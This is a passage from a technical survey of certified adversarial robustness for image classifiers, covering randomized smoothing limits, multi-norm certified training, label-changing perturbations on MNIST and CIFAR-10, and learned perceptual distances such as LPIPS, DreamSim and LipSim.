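4. Certify the ℓ2 radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, if σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. Doubling σ would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but the network makes more mistakes on noisier images.

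The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability because it is computed from a sample. The sample size also limits the radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001. With those settings, even a unanimous vote only shows that pA is at least 0.9993, so no image can have a certified radius above 0.80 when σ is 0.25. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit to only 0.95.

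The guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball around the image because the density of Gaussian noise depends only on the noise's ℓ2 length. The noisy copies are therefore spread equally in every direction around the image. Changing the image by v shifts their distribution by v, and the overlap between the old and new distributions depends only on the ℓ2 length of v.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in 2019, according to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The proof considers the worst network that fits the observed probabilities. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, this network has flat decision boundaries at right angles to v. If the image moves a distance r towards the rival class, the winner's probability falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the rival's rises from pB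 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r reaches the certified radius. Beyond that radius this network fails, so no larger ℓ2 radius can be proved from pA and pB alone.

### Comparing the two clouds

A different proof compares the clouds using a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is a second choice of distance, and *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) works out how this choice affects the radius.

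The proof first finds the smallest divergence between the observed class probabilities and any probabilities with a different top class. For a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two classes, the nearest such case is a tie. The proof then writes the divergence between the two Gaussian clouds in terms of σ and the ℓ2 distance between the images. Applying the same classifier to both clouds can't increase their divergence, so the prediction can't change as long as the clouds' divergence is smaller than the minimum needed for a different top class.

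The table gives the resulting ℓ2 radius for two classes and σ = 0.25. Hayes's printed formulas for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation each seem to have a misplaced factor of 2, so the table uses corrected versions.

| Comparison of the clouds | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Neyman–Pearson) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Total variation | 0.26 | 0.33 |
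| Hellinger | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Every row uses the same network, noise and votes, so the model's real robustness is the same and only the strength of the proof differs. Total variation does slightly better than chi-squared at 0.9 and much worse at 0.99, so the best divergence can depend on how confident the classifier is.

### Limits in high dimensions

An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.5/255 on a 32×32 colour image and 0.2/255 on a 224×224 one. Other kinds of noise might be expected to do better for ℓ∞, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that a broad class of them can't improve much on this. They consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across the d values, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. If pA is at least 1/2, the largest ℓp radius that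 anyone can certify from pA and pB is at most

(σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p))) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

For ℓp norms with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the input dimension d grows, and for ℓ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already gives a radius that shrinks at the same rate.

Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values. Independent noise partly cancels out in a sum, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by t raises the sum by the full td. A t of around σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote, and this perturbation has an ℓp norm of t · d^(1/p), or about σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

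Box-shaped noise gives an even smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise, even though an ℓ∞ ball is also a box. For noise spread uniformly between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues show that the radius must be below 2b/d. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and 3,072 values, this limit is about 0.07/255, a twentieth of the Gaussian radius in the example. The limit is so low because shifting a box slightly along its diagonal reduces its overlap with the original in every dimension, and the losses multiply.

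*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) derives which noise suits which norm. Under the paper's definition of "optimal", the surfaces on which the best noise has constant density form the norm's Wulff crystal, a shape that physicists use to describe how crystals settle. This shape is a sphere for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ1, even though the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole change into one value, and a cube shifted along one axis loses little overlap with its original position. Uniform noise between −b and b gives an ℓ1 radius of 2b(pA − 1/2), however many values the image has.

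On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, replacing the earlier method's Laplace noise with uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 40% to 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, and from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4. Also changing the training method raised accuracy at radius 4 to 39%.

No choice of noise shape solves the problem for ℓ∞. Yang and colleagues also prove that a method that uses only label probabilities can't certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). This result covers every noise distribution, including ones that vary from image to image, unlike the result of Kumar and colleagues.

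Both results concern what someone can prove about every network with the same label probabilities, so a particular smoothed network may be robust well beyond the limit. The 1/√d rate also assumes that σ stays fixed as images grow. Kumar and colleagues note that if σ grew along with √d, the noise would overwhelm images whose values lie between 0 and 1. However, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) recount in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a larger image is the same scene at a higher resolution, neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other, and a network can average away much of the extra noise. The limit is more serious when the extra values contain new information.

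### Ways around the limits

One way to prove a stronger guarantee is to collect more information about the network. Double sampling, which Kumari and colleagues describe, also measures the label probabilities under a second, truncated noise distribution. Its inventors prove that it can certify an ℓ2 radius of order √d, which would cancel the loss in converting to ℓ∞. It adds computation to a method that already needs around 100,000 runs of the network per image for large radii. Another approach first reduces the number of dimensions, assuming that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images.

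Dual smoothing, from Xia and colleagues, splits an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels. It adds noise to each half, classifies each with its own network and adds the two networks' probabilities. The certified ℓ2 radius is (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(pA for one half) + Φ⁻¹(pA for the other)). If both probabilities are 0.9 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for ordinary smoothing. The improvement is a factor of √2, provided each network is as confident with half the pixels as a single network is with all of them. Xia and colleagues report gains in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

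They present the method as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality, by which they mean an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that shrinks as 1/√d when the total length of the noise stays fixed. Their illustration keeps that length fixed by setting σ to 1/√d. If σ is fixed instead, the typical length of the noise grows as √d and the bound doesn't shrink. Their guarantee covers only ℓ2, so the separate limit for ℓ∞ remains.

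Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, choose a distance first and then design the noise to fit it. Their method divides the range of each pixel value into bins with randomly placed dividers, and gives the network only the bin that each value falls in. If the bins have width Λ, the chance that a divider separates two values is their difference divided by Λ, up to a maximum of 1. The network's average output therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/Λ under ℓ1. By also varying the bin width at random, they can make this chance follow any smooth, increasing, concave function of the difference that stays between 0 and 1. This gives certificates for distances in which each further change to the same value adds relatively less to the distance. Because digital images have only 256 levels per value, the method can compute the average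 exactly over a small, fixed set of bin placements, which makes the certificate certain rather than probabilistic.

### Certifying against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh observed in 2019 that robustness to attacks under one norm need not carry over to another. They trained networks on several kinds of attack, using either the average loss across the attacks or the largest, and Maini and colleagues developed the worst-case approach in 2020. The resulting networks resisted attacks but had no certificates. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* applies similar ideas to certified training. Its method trains networks on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together and adds a penalty that keeps the bounds for the two norms similar.

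The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images. The last column counts images certified under all three norms.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Both, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| Both, fine-tuned from ℓ∞ | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

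How much accuracy a network loses by covering several norms depends on which single-norm network it is compared with. Compared with the ℓ∞ network, the one trained from scratch on both norms loses about two points of ordinary accuracy and two points of ℓ∞ certified accuracy, and gains 22 points of ℓ2 certified accuracy. Compared with the ℓ2 network, it loses 29 points of ordinary accuracy and 28 points of ℓ2 certified accuracy. Most of the loss therefore comes from requiring an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255, which greatly reduces accuracy even on its own. Fine-tuning certifies a few more images under all three norms, but loses another nine points of ordinary accuracy.

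Like the scores of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the ℓ2 network's score of 0.0 under ℓ∞ measures what the verifier could prove, not how easy the network is to fool.

On easier tasks, training on both norms lowers ordinary accuracy little, if at all. For handwritten digits, training on both from scratch lowered it from 98.7% to 98.0%, compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, and raised the share of images certified under all three norms from 38.5% to 70.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with much smaller radii, one version of the method improved both ordinary accuracy and the certified share. Training on both norms can also help with changes that neither norm describes well. Across three combinations of rotation, shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness on CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy was 28.1% for the ℓ∞ network, 12.2% for the ℓ2 network and up to 34.9% for the networks trained on both.

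### Current accuracies for ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The next table compares strong CIFAR-10 results for each norm. The ℓ2 rows come from Hu and colleagues, who trained a network of 512 million parameters with extra synthetic images. The ℓ∞ result at 2/255 comes from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the one at 8/255 is for the ℓ∞ network in the previous table. Both ℓ∞ networks were trained with methods that build on IBP. Melis and colleagues reported state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results on several benchmarks in June 2026, so the ℓ∞ rows may understate what is now possible.

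| Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.8% | 36.3% |

The ℓ2 network has a higher certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 than the ℓ∞ network has at 8/255, but this does not show that it is far more robust, because the radii are measured in different norms. If a change is spread evenly over 3,072 values, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows each value to move by only 0.65/255, while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows each to move by up to 8/255. The networks also differ in size and training data.

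Converting the radii allows a limited comparison. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, so the ℓ2 network has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at that ℓ∞ radius. That is not far below the ℓ∞ network's 62.7% at 2/255, and the ℓ2 network's ordinary accuracy is 13 points higher. However, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than four times the largest in the table. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certify 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. For 224×224 images, that converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255, which is less than one 8-bit step.

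Attacks show how much of the difference comes from the proofs. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* also attacks its ℓ2-certified network with ℓ∞ changes. At 2/255, the network still classifies 68.8% of images correctly, slightly more than the 65.9% for the ℓ∞ network in the table. Its ℓ2 certificates, which cover 42.5% of images at 108/255, prove much less robustness than this when converted to ℓ∞. The network is therefore about as robust to small ℓ∞ changes as one trained for them, although its certificates can't prove it. It is clearly less robust to larger changes. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack drops to 21.0%, while a network trained for ℓ∞ at that radius keeps 35.7%.

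## Certified inputs whose true label has changed

An image counts toward the certified accuracies in the last section if the network provably gives its original label to every image in the ball around it. This score is appropriate only if that label is still correct for all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover some changes that make no difference to a person if the ball is too small, so the network can still get those wrong. A ball that is too large includes images that now show something else, and the proof then establishes that the network misclassifies them.

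Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study both errors in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A sensitivity adversarial example is the familiar kind, in which the prediction changes but the true label doesn't. An invariance adversarial example has a new true label but gets the old prediction. Standard robustness tests can't detect this second error because they treat the original label as correct for every image in the ball, so they count the old prediction as correct.

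A classifier can become very robust by discarding information. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most small changes disappear in the rounding, so the classifier is highly robust under ℓ∞. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can round to the same pixels, in which case the classifier gives them the same label.

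### When no radius fits

Choosing the radius more carefully does not always help. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label. If a distance is misaligned, then for some image x, an image x₁ with the same label is at least as far away as an image x₂ with a different label. Any ball around x that includes x₁ also includes x₂.

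In the paper's example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. An ℓ2 ball centered on the original photograph therefore contains either both changed images or neither. The same thing will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

A radius that is too large is worse than one that is too small. A network certified on a ball that contains x₂ must misclassify x₂. If the ball is too small to contain x₁, the network has no guarantee at x₁ but may still classify it correctly.

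### Digits that people read differently

To find out how often standard radii are too large, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grey images. For each digit, they looked for a small change that would make people read it as a different digit:

1. Take the training images of other digits, and make copies rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
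2. Find the copy closest to the original image. For ℓ∞, they also chose which digit to aim for, so that a 1 always moved towards a 7 or a 4.
3. For ℓ∞, move every pixel towards its value in the copy, by at most ε.
4. For ℓ0, group the pixels that differ substantially into regions, try changing each combination of regions, and use a generative model to pick the most convincing result.

One author also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the change. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of people gave it the same new label. The labels were reliable, since everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits.

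At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the true label changed for 21% of the automatically altered digits and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. This gap shows that the automatic method misses many label changes that are possible within the ball, so its success rates are better read as lower limits. The ℓ0 method changed the label of 55% of digits, and its successful changes altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

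On images that are nearly pure black and white, a radius of 0.4 lets an attacker fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, some of which people still read as before. It agreed with people on about 60% of the 100 (the paper's introduction gives 60% and its results section 63%). On the 50 hand-made digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

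The proof is correct, since the network does keep its answer throughout the ball, but 87% is not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. By the theorem of Mangal and colleagues from the first section, it would be one if the true label also stayed the same throughout the ball, and at 0.4 it doesn't for most digits. They consider this assumption feasible because natural inputs with different labels lie far apart. But MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits that are nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. Someone who measured the distances between images in the dataset could therefore find the classes well separated and still miss every one of these label changes.

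Training for robustness made this error more common. On the digits altered at radius 0.3 whose true label had changed, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while the labels of a network trained at that radius with the method of Mądry and colleagues never did. On the successful ℓ0 changes, the match rate was 80% for the undefended network and 38% for a network designed to resist ℓ0 attacks. Each figure comes from only part of a set of 100 digits, so the exact differences are uncertain, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one on every set. The match rate also fell steadily as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

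Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can score well on the test set without using what people see because some features predict the label in the dataset but don't determine it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to pixels hardly affect that number. They also construct a task in which the sign of one feature, equal to ½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, almost always has the same sign in the cleaned-up training and test data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfectly accurate on this data under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99, although changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can reverse the true label.

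Training on digits that had also been slightly rotated and shifted made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

Researchers still use some of these radii. In 2026, Melis and colleagues followed other recent work in testing their certified networks on MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3. If changes of up to 0.3 can make people read about a quarter of digits differently, then a certified accuracy well above 75% at that radius must include some images on which the network is provably wrong.

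### How hard it is to build an aligned distance

A better distance might avoid both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as constructing a classifier that is always right.

Someone with an aligned distance can classify images without error by storing one labelled example of each class and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. This works because, by the definition of alignment, the example from the image's own class is closer than all the others. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

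The proof is correct, but a certificate needs much less than an aligned distance. An aligned distance has to place any two pictures of cats, whatever their breed, pose or background, closer together than a cat and anything that is not a cat. A certificate at x needs only a ball in which the true label stays the same, so its radius must be smaller than ε*(x). Ordinary ℓ∞ distance can provide such a ball if the radius is small enough, such as 1/255, the precision of 8-bit images. The lemma does not limit how many other harmless changes a safe ball could include under a better distance.

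A variation on the proof applies to a distance that is only nearly aligned. Suppose we pick a random image, a random example of its own class and a random example of any other given class, and the probability that the distance fails to place the image closer to the example of its own class is at most δ. With C classes, the nearest-example classifier makes C − 1 such comparisons, so its error rate is at most (C − 1)δ on average. For ten classes and δ = 1%, that is 9%. A nearly aligned distance therefore gives a fairly good classifier. Since fairly good classifiers already exist, this result doesn't suggest that such a distance is impossible to find.

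An attacker looks for exceptions, but δ is an average over natural images. If engineers compute the distance with an imperfect classifier, an attacker may fool that classifier too, which is the objection Mangal and colleagues raise to using a second network.

Even a perfect distance, equal to 0 between images with the same true label and 1 otherwise, would be little use for certification. A ball of radius ½ around a picture of a cat would contain every possible picture of a cat, so certifying the ball would mean proving that the network recognizes all of them.

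A more promising aim is a distance whose balls never include a change of label, though they may leave out some harmless changes. Lemma 4 does not rule out such a distance, but experiments are needed to show whether one fitted to human judgements comes close.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

MNIST is unusual because networks can be made robust on it at very large radii. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They wanted to know why the best networks withstood attacks on only about 71% of images when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. Their results concern attacks rather than certificates, but a certificate at that radius would cover the same perturbations.

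They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss, a measure of error under attack. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fitted value of E is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. A second formula gives 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%, so the exact limit depends on the choice of formula. It is also a long extrapolation. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰.

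Their best network withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. These are the closest match to the altered digits, because each now seems to show something else. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

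Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on all the attacked images. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The estimate also relies on three members of the authors' research group, who correctly labelled about 64% of the other 2,629 images on average. They did better on the unattacked originals of those images but still mislabelled more than a tenth of them, so some of their errors come from small, unclear photographs and not from the attack.

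The estimate could also underestimate how often the true label changes within the ball. AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, not people, and the hand-made digits show how much more often a label can change when someone tries to change it. The human estimate is close to the 90% limit from the scaling formula, but this is weak evidence that the two have the same cause, because there were so few raters and the extrapolation was so long.

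Invalid images explain only part of the network's errors. Leaving them out raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but 1,902 of its 2,629 errors remain. They matter even less for current certificates. The ℓ∞ network in the last section had a certified accuracy of 36.3% at 8/255, far below any limit that invalid images would impose. On CIFAR-10, the main obstacle is still that networks are not robust enough and proofs are too weak, whereas on MNIST some certificates already cover inputs whose true label has changed.

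The best score on this benchmark has barely changed since. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, at 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, ranked second. It scores 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against the strongest known attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model, based on the AutoAttack score alone. All 98 models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

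### What a certificate tells its user

Another criticism, which applies at any radius, is that a constant prediction can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within a given distance of the input. They imagine a classifier that has learned nothing and gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input. With two classes and noise of σ = 0.25, the randomized smoothing formula still gives every image a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.17.

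An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may therefore provide "security theater". They add that attackers can use certified radii to work out where not to search, and recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

Mangal and colleagues consider a model that checks each input as it arrives and declines to answer unless it can certify a fixed radius ε around it. They prove that if the model answers, the input is not an adversarial example. An attacker limited to changes of size ε must have started from an image within ε of the one received. The certificate covers that original image, so the model would have given it the same answer.

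These results are compatible. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 0.4, to a point where the wrong class has a certified radius of 0.2. A model that requires a radius of 0.5 will abstain. A model that reports whatever radius it can certify will return the wrong class with a certificate, which is the case that worries Cullen and colleagues. They accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius.

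The theorem also guarantees only that the attack did not change the model's answer. If the model was wrong about the original image, it will still be wrong about the altered one. If it was right about the original but the attacker has changed the true label, as with the hand-made digits, the unchanged answer is now wrong.

Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp robustness as a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. Every good model must meet a minimal requirement, but a correct model must fail this one if the true label changes within ε. Their claim is therefore sound for small radii and wrong for most digits at ε = 0.4. They would probably agree, since they say it would be unreasonable to expect the same output after a noticeable change of meaning.

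Researchers disagree more about the effects of training for ℓp robustness. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which such training improved robustness to other kinds of change and made networks easier to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues found that it made networks worse at noticing real changes to digits, even when the training radius was small. Both findings could be right, because they concern different abilities and the evidence of harm comes mainly from MNIST.

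Both groups also doubt that anyone can write down a perfect measure of similarity, but they draw different conclusions. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pursuing ℓp robustness may be "inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. Mangal and colleagues see ℓp distances as the cornerstone of formal verification, because a proof needs a precise specification. This is a good reason to define the allowed changes precisely, but they need not be an ℓp ball of pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues themselves mention certificates for rotations, which limit the angle of rotation instead.

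Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that people who hear the word "guarantee" may become complacent and neglect other defences. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with observations of people using certified models.

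## Distances learned from human perception

A network trained to recognize objects becomes insensitive to many of the changes that people ignore, such as a slight shift or a change in lighting. Researchers therefore estimate how different two images look by comparing what such a network computes from each. A certificate stated in this kind of distance could cover harmless changes that an ℓp ball leaves out. But Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker may also fool the network that measures the distance.

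### How LPIPS and DreamSim compare images

The best-known of these distances is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi use a simple version of it in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*:

1. Run both images through the same network, such as AlexNet, and record the activations, which are the intermediate outputs of its layers.
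2. At each position in a layer there is a list of activations, one per channel. Rescale each list to an ℓ2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all of an image's numbers into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original LPIPS also scales the activations by weights fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance works well without these weights, so Laidlaw and colleagues leave them out. Their version is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it isn't quite a metric, because two different images can have the same φ.

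DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies more heavily on human judgements. According to *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), DreamSim passes each image through three large image networks and joins the resulting embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarize the whole image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their joined embeddings.

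Fu and colleagues fitted the DreamSim distance to NIGHTS, a dataset in which people choose which of two variations looks more like a reference image. The training penalizes the networks unless the chosen variation is at least 0.05 closer to the reference than the other one. Fitting raised DreamSim's agreement with people on the test choices from 90.8% to 96.2%.

DreamSim doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If three embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighboring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer pair is 1 apart, which is more than the two shorter distances combined. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) restore the inequality by taking the square root of the distance.

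When people judge which of two variations is closer to an image, their answers don't show how much the image can change before its label changes. Squaring every DreamSim distance would preserve the order of the distances, so its agreement with people would stay at 96.2%, but the same radius would generally cover a different set of images. These judgments can therefore support the choice of distance metric, but choosing a radius requires other evidence.

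### Training against perceptually small changes

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a study relevant to the radius. They showed people an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second image, and asked whether the two images were the same. Often, one was an altered copy of the other. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, changes to the JPEG encoding, small spatial distortions, recolouring, and two attacks of their own that search within an LPIPS ball. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People judged only 4.1% of identical pairs to be different.

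The LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a change. Even a distance computed with an untrained network tracked people's answers better than ℓ2 did. However, the 0.94 correlation is based on averages over many images, while a certificate has to hold for the worst change to each image.

They then trained classifiers on the most damaging changes they could find within an LPIPS ball. The table shows results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as percentages of test images. An image counts in the "all five" column only if the classifier withstands all the attacks in the five preceding columns on that image.

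| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The best perceptual classifier reaches 32.5% without training on any of the five attacks. It does slightly worse than the ℓ2-trained classifier against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, so its whole advantage comes from the spatial distortion and recolouring attacks, which pixel norms measure badly. It also computes LPIPS distance from its own activations, so the LPIPS ball changes shape during training.

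All of these figures come from attacks, not proofs, and a stronger attack makes them much lower. Laidlaw and colleagues' Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which searches for errors within an LPIPS ball, reduces the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) extends the method by adding a penalty on how much the classifier's outputs vary within the ball, which improved some of the CIFAR-10 results. At the smaller of two training radii, the penalty raised accuracy against four attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%. At the larger radius, it raised that accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%, but it raised accuracy against LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%.

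More recent work no longer relies on one distance to cover every attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that defences meant for unforeseen attacks, including perceptual training, don't reach high robustness across attacks. They propose updating a deployed model whenever a new kind of attack is discovered. Their theorem bounds the difference between a model's losses under two attacks by how far each attack can move the model's class scores, measured in ℓ2. Penalizing that movement raised accuracy against ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks together by 5.48 points. The threat model is a growing list of known attacks, so a model has only limited protection against a new attack until it is updated.

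### Fooling the distance itself

An attacker can make a learned distance too large for a change that nobody can see, or too small between pictures of different things. In the first case, the certified ball leaves out a harmless change. In the second, it includes a picture that should have a different label.

Small changes to an image can cause both mistakes. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 ImageNet images by an ℓ2 change of at most 1. The average DreamSim distance between an original and its altered copy was about 0.6, which is large for DreamSim. They also altered the reference images in NIGHTS. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%, and a change of 2 cut it to 0.9%. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a change of 0.5 would alter each pixel value by less than one 8-bit step.

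Croce and colleagues altered unsafe images so that a learned distance placed them too close to safe ones. They built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of the closest image in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter recognized 95.6% of unsafe images. After ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, it recognized 5.4%, and 84.0% of the unsafe images were closest to a safe one.

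A learned distance therefore needs its own robustness guarantee, and that guarantee must be defined with a second distance. If the second distance is also learned, it needs a guarantee too. The chain ends only when someone chooses a distance that no network computes, which has usually been an ℓp norm.

### LipSim's certificate in ℓ2

LipSim, the distance that Ghazanfari and colleagues built, ends the regress with ℓ2. Its network f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under ℓ2, and every embedding has length 1. As in DreamSim, the distance d is 1 minus the cosine. For any images x and y and any change δ to x,

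|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is the inner product, so the left side equals |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩|. This is at most the length of f(x + δ) − f(x), which is at most ‖δ‖₂.

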